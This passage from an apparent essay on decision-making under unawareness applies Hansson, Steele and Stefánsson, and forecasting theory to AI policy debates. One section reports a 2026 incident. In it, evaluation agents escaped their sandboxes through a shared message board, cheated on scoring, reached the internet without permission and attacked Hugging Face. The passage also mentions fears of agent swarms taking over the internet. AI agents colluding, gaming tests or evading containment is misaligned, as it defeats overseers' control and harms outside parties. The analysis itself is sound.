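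An outcome can also be partly listed. Hansson arranges some worries about genetic engineering from vague to specific, starting with "unforeseen catastrophic consequences" and ending with a modified AIDS virus that spreads like influenza. Biologists could rule out the virus without ruling out the first worry. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) concentrate on the extreme case, possibilities that nobody ever imagines and that therefore never receive a probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use a wider definition, under which a person is unaware of a possibility if they couldn't take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Early industrialists who had no idea that they could warm the planet were unaware in this sense, and so is someone who forgets a familiar danger for an afternoon, because both leave the possibility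 out of their decisions.

### Why "something else" is hard to add

The probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1. Suppose a company asks what will cause the first serious accident with its new AI system, and its engineers put 0.6 on misuse by a customer and 0.4 on a mistake by the system. They have left no probability for any other cause. If another cause is possible, 0.6 and 0.4 are conditional probabilities that assume the cause is one of these two.

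The obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call a catch-all. The list is then complete on paper, but somebody has to choose a probability for the new entry, and there is nothing to count. (The principle of insufficient reason would give it one in three, simply because the list now has three entries.)

The catch-all must also be given a utility, and the choice can depend on this guess about something nobody can describe. In the earlier release example, with a 3 percent chance that the system is unsafe, going ahead was worth 6.7 and waiting 5.52. Now suppose that going ahead also has a 1 percent chance of leading to "something else." If that is a disaster worth −200, the value of going ahead drops to 0.99 × 6.7 − 2, or about 4.6, and the company should wait. If it is a benefit worth 200, the value rises to about 8.6, and the company should go ahead. The two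 options tie when "something else" is worth about −111, only slightly worse than the −100 already in the table for an unsafe release.

Evidence helps little with this guess. When the engineers find odd entries in a log, they can estimate how likely those entries would be if a customer were misusing the system, but not how likely they would be if the cause were "something else."

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the idea of a complete catch-all makes sense. It would have to cover all possibilities except those on the list, and it is hard to see how a person could grasp all possibilities without being able to describe some of them. They also point out that many people never suspect that their list is incomplete. A theory that gave everyone a catch-all would misdescribe how these people reason.

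### When a new outcome turns up

Somebody at the company now points out that many copies of the system might cause the first accident by working together on something nobody asked for. The engineers give this a probability of 0.2. What should they do with the 0.6 and the 0.4?

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the probabilities of the old outcomes should keep their ratio, a principle they called reverse Bayesianism. The principle doesn't help the engineers choose the new outcome's probability of 0.2, but it determines how they divide the remaining 0.8. Misuse falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and mistakes to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so misuse is still one and a half times as likely as a mistake. If the engineers later ruled out the new outcome, ordinary Bayesian updating would return these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

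Steele and Stefánsson argue that learning of a new possibility should leave your relative confidence in the old ones unchanged only if it has no bearing on them. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. If you had put an affair at 0.6 and an innocent friendship at 0.4, you might now reasonably put them at 0.1 and 0.9. Similarly, once physicists had heard of special relativity, they changed their relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving.

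A defender could say that these claims changed meaning once relativity was known, so the physicists were no longer comparing the same things. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc, and it would leave the principle with little to apply to. They allow that the principle may hold in narrower models like Karni and Vierø's, where the new possibilities exclude the old ones.

The company's three causes exclude one another, but the engineers should still hesitate to keep the old ratio. If copies of the system can pool what they find, a criminal who rents a thousand copies is more dangerous than the engineers had assumed, and misuse should become more likely relative to simple mistakes. Discoveries about AI systems will often change relative probabilities in this way, so the engineers should treat 0.48 and 0.32 as provisional.

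### Reasoning about one's own blind spots

People who suspect that their list is incomplete can still plan for surprises. Steele and Stefánsson add a column marked "??" to the decision table for a vague class of things that the person may have left out and might be able to fill in later. This class is much narrower than everything that could happen. People often reason this way, as when a cyclist deciding whether to ride to work allows for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of swooping magpies.

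The main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A minister might prefer the plan to doing nothing under every outcome the advisers can list, and still reject it because past surprises from major technologies have been disruptive. The minister would still be maximizing expected utility, but with a column added to the decision table for outcomes that nobody has listed.

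Steele and Stefánsson also propose a test of whether the number in that column is reasonable. Suppose you give sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some other weather that you can't name 0.2. If you think that learning what the other weather was would be equally likely to raise your 0.2 to 0.3 or lower it to 0.1, your 0.2 passes the test. But if you expect it to rise on average, you should raise it now, unless you think that the experience would distort your judgment. Similarly, an AI forecaster who has raised their estimate of accidents after each of the last five surprises, and expects to raise it again after the sixth, should already have raised it.

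The test checks only whether a person's numbers agree with their own expectations. It doesn't supply those expectations, and past surprises are a mixed guide to what they should be. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Nobody in charge considered the climate, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. In the 1920s Australians released a moth that eradicated an invasive cactus, but some of the other species they introduced to control pests were much less successful.

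### Hansson's dilemma and his tests

In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to produce polywater, a supposed new form of water. The writer feared that it would grow at the expense of ordinary water until it had replaced all the water on Earth and killed everything. Scientists soon showed that polywater doesn't exist, and Hansson notes that they might still not know this if they had heeded the warning. Any act could have terrible effects that nobody foresees. Even raising government officials' pensions might lead, through a long chain of events, to nuclear war. Nobody could do anything if every unknown possibility counted, but ignoring them all would allow the release of a genetically altered earthworm into the soil as soon as biologists had dealt with every specific worry.

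Hansson doesn't expect to find an exact rule for telling the serious cases from the silly ones. He suggests checking whether one option involves more unknowns than the other, whether the thing is new, whether its effects have known limits in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system in balance. These checks give different results for training a much stronger AI system than for deploying it.

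Unforeseen outcomes are harder to rule out when a technology is new. Physicists have sometimes feared that a new particle accelerator would create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They set the fear aside because particles from space, with as much energy or more, strike the Earth all the time without destroying it. Developers of AI have no such natural experiment. They can study weaker systems, and a small step beyond a well-understood system is less novel than a large one. But a modest gain in ability may come with longer tasks, new tools and many more copies, in a combination that nobody has tried.

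The effects of training seem more limited in space and time than those of deployment. Training happens in particular data centers, and the developer can delete the resulting model, whereas a deployed system can reach most countries within days and nobody can recall published weights. But Hansson requires that people *know* the effects are limited, and training and testing meet that condition only as long as containment works. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

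A complex system such as the atmosphere may never recover its balance after a major disturbance. Hansson counts economies among such systems and argues that they should therefore be reformed piece by piece. Training a model disturbs little outside the data center if the model stays there, but deployment affects job markets, courts and the software that other companies depend on. An economist might reply that economies are never in balance for long and have absorbed many new technologies. That is a stronger reason for confidence in gradual releases, which give people time to adjust, than in sudden ones.

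### Does holding back avoid the unknown?

Hansson's remaining test is asymmetry, or whether one option involves more unknowns than the other. Introducing a new earthworm, for example, involves far more unknowns than keeping the old one. Raising pensions doesn't meet the test because, for all anyone knows, keeping them as they are is just as likely to cause a nuclear war, so the unknowns give no reason to prefer either option. Hansson treats asymmetry as necessary but not sufficient for taking unknown possibilities seriously. When they should be taken seriously, he thinks the obvious remedy is to avoid the option with more unknowns.

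This works for the earthworm because if one laboratory keeps its worm in a jar, the soil stays as it was. An AI company has less control over what happens if it does nothing. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the break-in. (A company that wants to go ahead also has an interest in believing that its rivals will.)

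Suppose a company thinks its new system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody has listed, and that a rival has a 90 percent chance of releasing a similar system whatever the company does. If any system of this kind would cause the disaster, the risk is 2 percent if the company goes ahead and 1.8 percent (0.9 × 2) if it holds back, so holding back makes little difference. But if each system has its own peculiarities, and so a separate 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, going ahead carries a risk of about 3.8 percent that at least one system does so, and holding back cuts that risk by more than half, to 1.8 percent.

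The comparison depends on how similar the rival systems are and how likely the rival is to proceed, not on the exact size of these percentages, which are guesses about a catch-all and have all its faults. A treaty that reduced the rival's chance of proceeding from 90 percent to 10 would make a large difference in both cases. Governments acting together could therefore find the asymmetry strong where a single company considering the same system finds it weak.

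The other objection is that holding back also harms people, because a stronger system might find a cure for some disease years earlier. This harm is serious, but a delayed cure is a listed outcome. People can estimate how many patients die of the disease each year and how likely the system is to help, and enter the result in an ordinary column of the table. The harm from delay may outweigh the unknown dangers, but those dangers would still be just as unequal between the two options.

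A better argument for symmetry is that unforeseen dangers will arise even without stronger AI, and a stronger system might protect people from some of them, which nobody hopes the new earthworm will do. Still, people have long experience of a world without such systems and none of a world with them, so deployment probably adds more unknown dangers than it removes. The asymmetry therefore seems real for a decision that binds every developer. But Hansson's remedy assumes that some option avoids the unknown, and a company acting alone may not have one.

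### Writing the list longer

Another response is to look for the missing outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. It proposes a permanent institution to identify events in the third group. One team would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The organizers would add the results to a running estimate of the total risk, publish the story and commission another.

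Their precedent is an American program for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, although no such attack has happened. In one of their own stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it in the New York subway. Such details also help readers find the points where someone could have prevented the attack.

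In the proposal's mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is its yearly frequency, λ, times its average damage, ξ. An event that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who relies on the historical record and has a one-in-four chance of having thought of the event will, on average, count $0.5 billion of that loss and miss the other $1.5 billion. In general, if π is the chance of having thought of the event, the analyst misses an average of (1 − π)λξ a year.

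The formula proves less than it seems to, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true figure, which nobody knows. The model also assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about damage average out to zero. It would therefore show a benefit even if they were guessing wildly. The precedent also covers only half of the proposal. The Atlanta request was for an estimate of the losses, not of the bomb's probability, and insurers know what they insure near that corner. For AI catastrophes the probability is the disputed part, and everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about unsupported numbers applies to it.

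Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is still a good idea, because underwriters who didn't invent a story are freer to call it far-fetched. The process could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected dangers. Carpenter and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Writers may stick to stories that resemble ones they already know. The model treats catastrophes as independent, although real ones can trigger each other. A hostile AI system might learn from the published stories what people are watching for and do something else, so some stories would have to stay secret. People who have worked through many scenarios may also become too confident that few are left.

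### What earlier lists contained before July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a way to check how specific such lists had been. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and ran its agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The agents discovered that they could leave one another notes in an internal software store that the sandboxes shared, and used it as a message board. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), says about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13.

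According to OpenAI, the agents divided up the work, traded help and sometimes called themselves a "swarm." They concentrated on tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already obtained the required answers by cheating but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the program didn't contain.

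Part of this was on everybody's list, since researchers had known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to get high scores. OpenAI recalls a boat-racing game in which an agent kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Some lists also included cooperation between agents, in very general terms. Toby Shevlane and colleagues warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which Carpenter and colleagues quote, that a model might behave unexpectedly in a "dynamic, multi-agent environment" and that very capable models could find "creative strategies" for reaching their goals.

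*Dark Speculation*, published seven months before the incident, gives four examples of catastrophic risk: disrupted infrastructure, compromised energy systems, biological weapons and military escalation. Agents that attack another company to pass a test don't fit any of them well. The incident was far less destructive than those catastrophes, so leaving it out is a small failing. But neither the four examples nor the passages from Shevlane and colleagues describe isolated agents building a message board during an evaluation.

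The general warnings were correct, but they would have been of little use to an engineer setting up the software store. A story about agents leaving notes for each other would have suggested checking whether the sandboxes shared any place where one agent could write and another could read.

By July, though, the main problem was missing information rather than a lack of imagination. An agent had left the first note on May 12, and later that month a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the software store in early July didn't know about the board. Their staff accidentally wiped it while rebuilding the store, the evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built another. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, those leaders were unaware that agents might use such a board, even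 though their colleagues had seen one do so in May.

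## Missing options and disagreement over what is being decided

OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the message board, so they had no reason to consider making the software store read-only for agents. They missed this option because they had overlooked an outcome, but people can miss options even when they understand every outcome on their list. They can also disagree about what they are deciding.

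Hansson distinguishes two degrees of uncertainty about options. The list of options may be unfinished or, more seriously, the decision horizon may be undetermined, meaning that it isn't settled what is being decided. The 2026 argument over slowing AI development involved both.

### Acting on an unfinished list

Hansson describes three strategies for a government that may not yet know the best way to dispose of its nuclear waste. Under closure, the government picks a known method and carries it out, accepting that a better one may come too late. Under active postponement, it keeps the waste in temporary storage while engineers look for a better method. (Waiting without looking is passive postponement.) Under semi-closure, it buries the waste now but keeps looking, so it has to bury the waste in a way that lets a later government dig it up.

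Hansson suggests five questions for choosing among the three.

| Question | "Yes" counts against |
|---|---|
| Do all the available options have serious drawbacks? | Closure |
| Does the problem get worse with time? | Active postponement |
| Is the best reversible option much worse than the best option overall? | Semi-closure |
| Is it costly to search for new options? | Active postponement and semi-closure |
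| Is there a substantial risk that nobody will follow through on the search? | Semi-closure, and especially active postponement |

A "no" only removes an objection, and a decision can easily get a "yes" on all five questions. Nuclear waste does fairly well on the question about time, because it slowly becomes less radioactive and can stay in the temporary store as long as the store holds. Follow-through is a bigger worry, because a government can save money every year by cutting the search.

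### Four proposals from 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the automation of AI research. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time" and that nobody yet has the technical and political tools to slow all the leading developers at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would add an option to the decision table. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they did not ask anyone to change the pace yet. The request is closest to semi-closure, because development continues while people prepare to reconsider it.

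Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement and later proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This is also semi-closure, with a short postponement in every round of development.

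Supporters of a general pause want active postponement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If China refuses, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines postponement with closure. It would pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban is closure because Congress would be choosing one option for good.

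Continuing as now is also the option closest to closure, because companies could still change their products but the government would have stopped looking for other rules. The best-known defender of this option is David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who said of the warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to keep AI companies in line.

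### How the proposals fare

Sacks and the rest disagree mainly about whether the present course has serious drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. If Sacks is right that such fears are exaggerated, there is little to say against closure. A permanent ban has serious drawbacks too, since it would give up whatever superintelligence might do for medicine even if researchers later learned to build it safely. Hansson's question therefore counts against the permanent half of the Sanders bill as well as against continuing as now.

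The main difficulty with a pause is that if only some AI developers pause, the others catch up in the meantime. Temporary storage of nuclear waste doesn't have this problem, because one country's waste doesn't become more dangerous when another country buries its own. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states could catch up, and he thinks they must not build advanced AI first. He also points to the benefits of AI and says he believes people can build it safely.

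The strength of the objection about China depends on how long a delay safety requires. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. Acting alone, it could then delay by two months, and perhaps by five, without losing its lead, but not by several years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that the United States needs a deal with China. Amodei writes as if American precautions could provide most of the safety needed. Both take the competition seriously and disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

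The July request also carries a risk of acting too late, though a less obvious one. Its signers fear that automated research will make progress much faster. If that happens before anyone has built the tools for slowing down, the tools will come too late, and development will have continued at full speed in the meantime. Some of that development would be irreversible, because nobody can make rivals forget a method.

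Amodei's waiting period is more reversible, because a company that has waited can still go ahead. Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. People eager for the benefits of AI would lose little from such a delay, but people who want more time for safety research would also gain little. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, the initial waiting period would provide less than half of even one extra year, so the plan depends heavily on its other parts and on whether the agency lengthens the wait.

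A company that slows down by itself faces a different drawback, because its competitors can catch up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because the delay may use up a good part of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

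The search for better options costs money too, and Sacks objects to who would pay. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. If an audit costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue will barely notice, but a startup with $3 million may have to close. A law covering only the most advanced models would spare most startups, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

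Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious, because Amodei proposed slowing the race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is a reason to give the decision to somebody else, not to continue as now. There is also some evidence against the charge of capture. Companies that write their own rules usually want compliance to protect them from lawsuits and stricter local laws, but Amodei rejects protection from lawsuits and most of the protection from local laws. This doesn't address the point about fixed costs.

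Every proposal that keeps the question open is weak on follow-through. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen write that the eleven weeks from Amodei's first essay to the beginning of December brought no new laws and no real enforcement. The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and each company has a reason to keep going while its rivals do. A pause could also fail after it began if nobody did the research it was meant to allow. Amodei thinks proposals for a pause in 2023 had this problem, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he thinks today's models are far more informative. But researchers could study today's models during a pause too, so this part of his case for slowing down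 also supports active postponement.

Somebody would also have to enforce the pause. At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Such surveillance would be a serious drawback even if the ban were temporary. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many places can train such a model, since inspectors can watch a few giant data centers much more easily than thousands of small ones.

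### Which decision is it?

So far, the decision has been how fast AI development should go, but many people in the debate want to decide something narrower or broader. Hansson finds the same problem in the debate over nuclear waste, where he identifies four competing horizons for the decision. The right-hand column below gives an AI counterpart for each.

| Nuclear waste | AI |
|---|---|
| Given the existing reactors, how should a country dispose of the waste? | Given that a company has trained this model, should it release it? |
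| Given how people distribute and use energy, how should the country produce it? | Given that the company builds advanced AI, how should it go about it? |
| Given the rest of society, how should the country produce, distribute and use energy? | Given that other countries build advanced AI, how should this one compete? |
| How should people organize society? | Should anyone build superhuman AI at all? |

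In both columns, each question rests on an assumption that a question further down leaves open. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't ask whether it should have trained the model, and a country deciding how to compete doesn't ask whether there should be a competition. Hansson thinks a rational person could adopt any of the four nuclear horizons. The same seems true of the AI questions, so two people can reason well about "the AI decision" and reach unrelated answers.

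Asking a broader question can reveal more options. A country that asks only how to produce energy will compare power plants, but if it considers the whole energy system, it may find that using less energy is better than building any of them. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) similarly responds to the objection that advanced AI will save lives by suggesting that we develop specialized systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, instead of general superintelligence. A company deciding whether to release the general model it has just trained doesn't consider this option.

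A horizon can also cover too little time. Hansson's example is the smoker who is only going to have this one last cigarette. A company that judges each release separately may reason in the same way. Suppose it accepts a 1-in-200 chance of a serious accident each time because the new model is only a little stronger than the last. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident over twelve releases is about 6 percent, and the company may never have decided whether to accept that. But a very long horizon makes a decision too complicated to analyze.

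### Who gains from a wide or a narrow horizon

Hansson observes that people who want major social change usually prefer wide horizons, while defenders of the status quo prefer narrow ones that exclude it. Nuclear waste experts tend to ask only about disposal, the nuclear industry mostly asks how to produce energy, and environmentalists ask about the energy system or the whole of society. Professional decision analysts also prefer narrow horizons, partly because their mathematical models work better with them.

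Similarly, an AI company with a finished model gains when the question is whether to release it, because the training money is already spent and a refusal looks wasteful. Safety testers, like waste experts, work most easily on this question because they need a particular model to test. People who oppose superhuman AI gain from the widest question because "no" is a possible answer to it. But companies don't always prefer the narrowest question. A company asked whether it is being careful enough may benefit from talking about competition with China instead, because slowing down then looks like a danger to the country.

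The choice of horizon can also depend on a forecast. Amodei writes that the question was always both whether and how to build AI, because good choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small." Mowshowitz doubts this, and thinks Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If careful development would reduce the chance of disaster to one in ten thousand, it makes sense to spend most of the debate on how to be careful, but whether to build such systems would come first if the chance stayed at one in five however careful everybody was.

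### Subdivision and fusion

When people disagree about the horizon of a decision, Hansson recommends first trying subdivision, in which the parties agree that there are several decisions and give each its own horizon. Environmentalists would have to accept that nuclear waste already exists and that somebody must put it somewhere. The industry would have to accept that waste is a fair argument in debates about reactors, energy and even society as a whole. In AI, subdivision would mean that people who want to ban superintelligence help decide how to make existing models safe, and that companies accept incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in as evidence about whether to build much stronger models.

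Subdividing a decision can mislead when the parts affect each other. Each release earns money for the next model and may push rivals to hurry, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A series of sensible release decisions could therefore settle, before anyone has debated the question, whether superhuman AI gets built. Hansson's practical test is whether everyone involved can agree on the subdivision. If they can't, he recommends fusion, adopting the narrowest horizon that includes all the ones people have proposed. Nobody can then dismiss an argument merely for being too broad, but the decision becomes larger and more confusing.

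The Sanders bill is an attempt at subdivision, with temporary rules for advanced systems and a permanent ban on superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks, so lawyers would have to argue about which abilities count, and how many. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a more gradual division. According to VandeHei and Allen, the two men want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross each new threshold. That would divide the question of whether to build superhuman AI into smaller questions about how far to go, which might be easier to agree on but would also bring back the smoker's problem.

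### One number for several policies

Forecasts also have horizons, though forecasters seldom state them. Amodei complains about people who treat building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A single percentage encourages this view because it leaves out what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of an AI disaster by 2040 is 60 percent if there is no slowdown and 10 percent if there is one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall probability is an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each policy is:

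P(disaster) = P(disaster if slowdown) × P(slowdown) + P(disaster if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown)

= 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45

The forecaster will tell a journalist "45 percent," which is not the probability of disaster under either policy. An official who can bring about a slowdown needs both probabilities, 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, just as the student in the exam example needed the chances of passing with and without the book. A second forecaster might also say 45 percent but believe that a slowdown would not change the risk. Only the first forecaster gives the official a reason to act.

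A third forecaster might accept the 60 and the 10 but put the chance of a slowdown at 80 percent. The overall figure is then 0.08 + 0.12, or 20 percent. The first and third forecasters disagree only about politics, but readers will probably think the first is more pessimistic about the technology. The official would also be wrong to hear "20 percent," decide that the danger is too small to justify a slowdown, and cancel it. The figure was low mainly because the forecaster expected the slowdown to happen. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent without such a condition, so readers can't tell how much caution it already assumes.

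Stating the condition helps, but "slowdown" could mean anything from a 14-day wait at one company to a ten-year treaty, and the 10 percent is an average over everything the forecaster had in mind. If the list of policies is incomplete, the best policy may have no forecast. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, advises researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). For AI, that would mean asking forecasters for fewer dates and more comparisons between particular policies.

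### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored, the 10 percent if the slowdown happens or the 60 percent if it doesn't. In prediction markets, where people bet on future events, organizers refund bets whose condition fails. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) mentions these refunds as one reason markets have been slow to offer conditional questions. The difficulty also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a forecaster who feels sure that there will be no slowdown can say anything about what would follow one with little fear of a bad score. Over many conditional questions, one can still check a forecaster's calibration on those whose conditions came true, but this is less reassuring if the policies that governments adopt differ from the ones they reject.

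Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. In Alexander's example, if American voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a bad economy will tend to follow Democratic victories even if the Democrats do nothing to harm it. Similarly, an AI slowdown could look harmful because governments are more likely to slow AI development when AI looks dangerous.

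Suppose there are 200 equally likely futures. AI is hard to control in 100 of them and easy to control in the other 100, and a slowdown halves the chance of disaster in both groups. Frightening incidents lead to a slowdown in 80 of the futures where AI is hard to control, while only 20 of the others have a slowdown.

| | Slowdown | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 32 disasters in 80 futures | 16 disasters in 20 futures |
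| AI is easy to control | 2 disasters in 20 futures | 16 disasters in 80 futures |
| All futures | 34 disasters in 100 futures | 32 disasters in 100 futures |

Slowing down in all 200 futures would lead to 50 disasters, and never slowing down would lead to 100. Yet a perfect forecaster would give disaster a probability of 34 percent if there is a slowdown and 32 percent if there isn't, so an official who compared those figures would wrongly conclude that slowing down slightly raises the risk. To see the benefit, the official has to compare the two columns within a row, which means asking for forecasts conditional on both whether there is a slowdown and how hard AI is to control.

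Real forecasts would need many more such details. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human forecaster, but Alexander notes that an AI system could handle them. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

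The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building a civilization, to study the problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how often each result follows. This lets them score forecasts for both conditions and measure the decision's effect. They can't replay a real policy this way. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay compares a world with the waiting period to one without it. If Congress passes the rule, people may learn when AI research becomes fully automated under it, but they will have to rely on a model to estimate when that would have happened without the rule.

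## When a non-expert has reason to trust an expert

An official who wants to know the chance of an AI disaster with and without a slowdown has to get both figures from other people, and usually can't check their reasoning. The official therefore has to judge how reliable those people are, which is known as the problem of testimony. Similarly, a juror who didn't see the crime can't compare an eyewitness's story with what happened, but can ask whether the witness was there, how good her eyesight is and whether she has a reason to lie.

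In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. Some modern philosophers think a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Others hold that people are entitled to believe what they hear unless they have a stronger reason not to. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that this principle doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both. Trusting no source, which a Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) calls epistemic nihilism, doesn't help either, because the official still has to decide.

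### Hansson's strategies

Hansson proposes a separate strategy for each of the two causes of uncertainty about reliance. When recognized experts disagree, he suggests following the majority unless the minority's advice is more cautious. Suppose ten engineers examine the AI system from the earlier release example. If eight think it is unsafe, the company follows the majority and waits. If eight think it is safe, the company still waits, because the other two recommend the more cautious option. In a choice between releasing and waiting, the rule therefore gives a single worried engineer a veto, much as maximin expected utility did. That may be acceptable where waiting does little harm. The rule is less useful when people disagree about which option is the cautious one, as Amodei and the supporters of a pause do.

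Hansson also suggests, for this case, asking the experts how sure they are and giving more weight to the confident ones. This would work if confident experts were usually right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found reason to doubt that when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well he would do, but statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein later concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. It often depends on how consistent a person's information is, and weak evidence that repeats itself is very consistent. Weighting experts by confidence could therefore give the most influence to people who have heard the same weak argument many times.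 Weighting them by their calibration on past questions would be safer.

When people dispute who the experts are, Hansson recommends dividing the question until they can agree on an expert for each part. For example, security engineers could judge whether an AI system is likely to break out of its test environment, and hospital managers could judge what would happen if it gave bad advice to a thousand patients. If a part belongs to an established field, a board of reviewers from that field can decide who is competent.

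Some parts of a question may have no expert. For example, whether a 3 percent chance of a serious accident is too high depends partly on values. In *Uncertainty for uncertain decision makers*, Ongaro warns that officials who ask scientists to settle such a question also leave the value judgment to them. This can shield politicians from responsibility. It can also make the public suspicious of science, because people notice the political content of what the scientists say.

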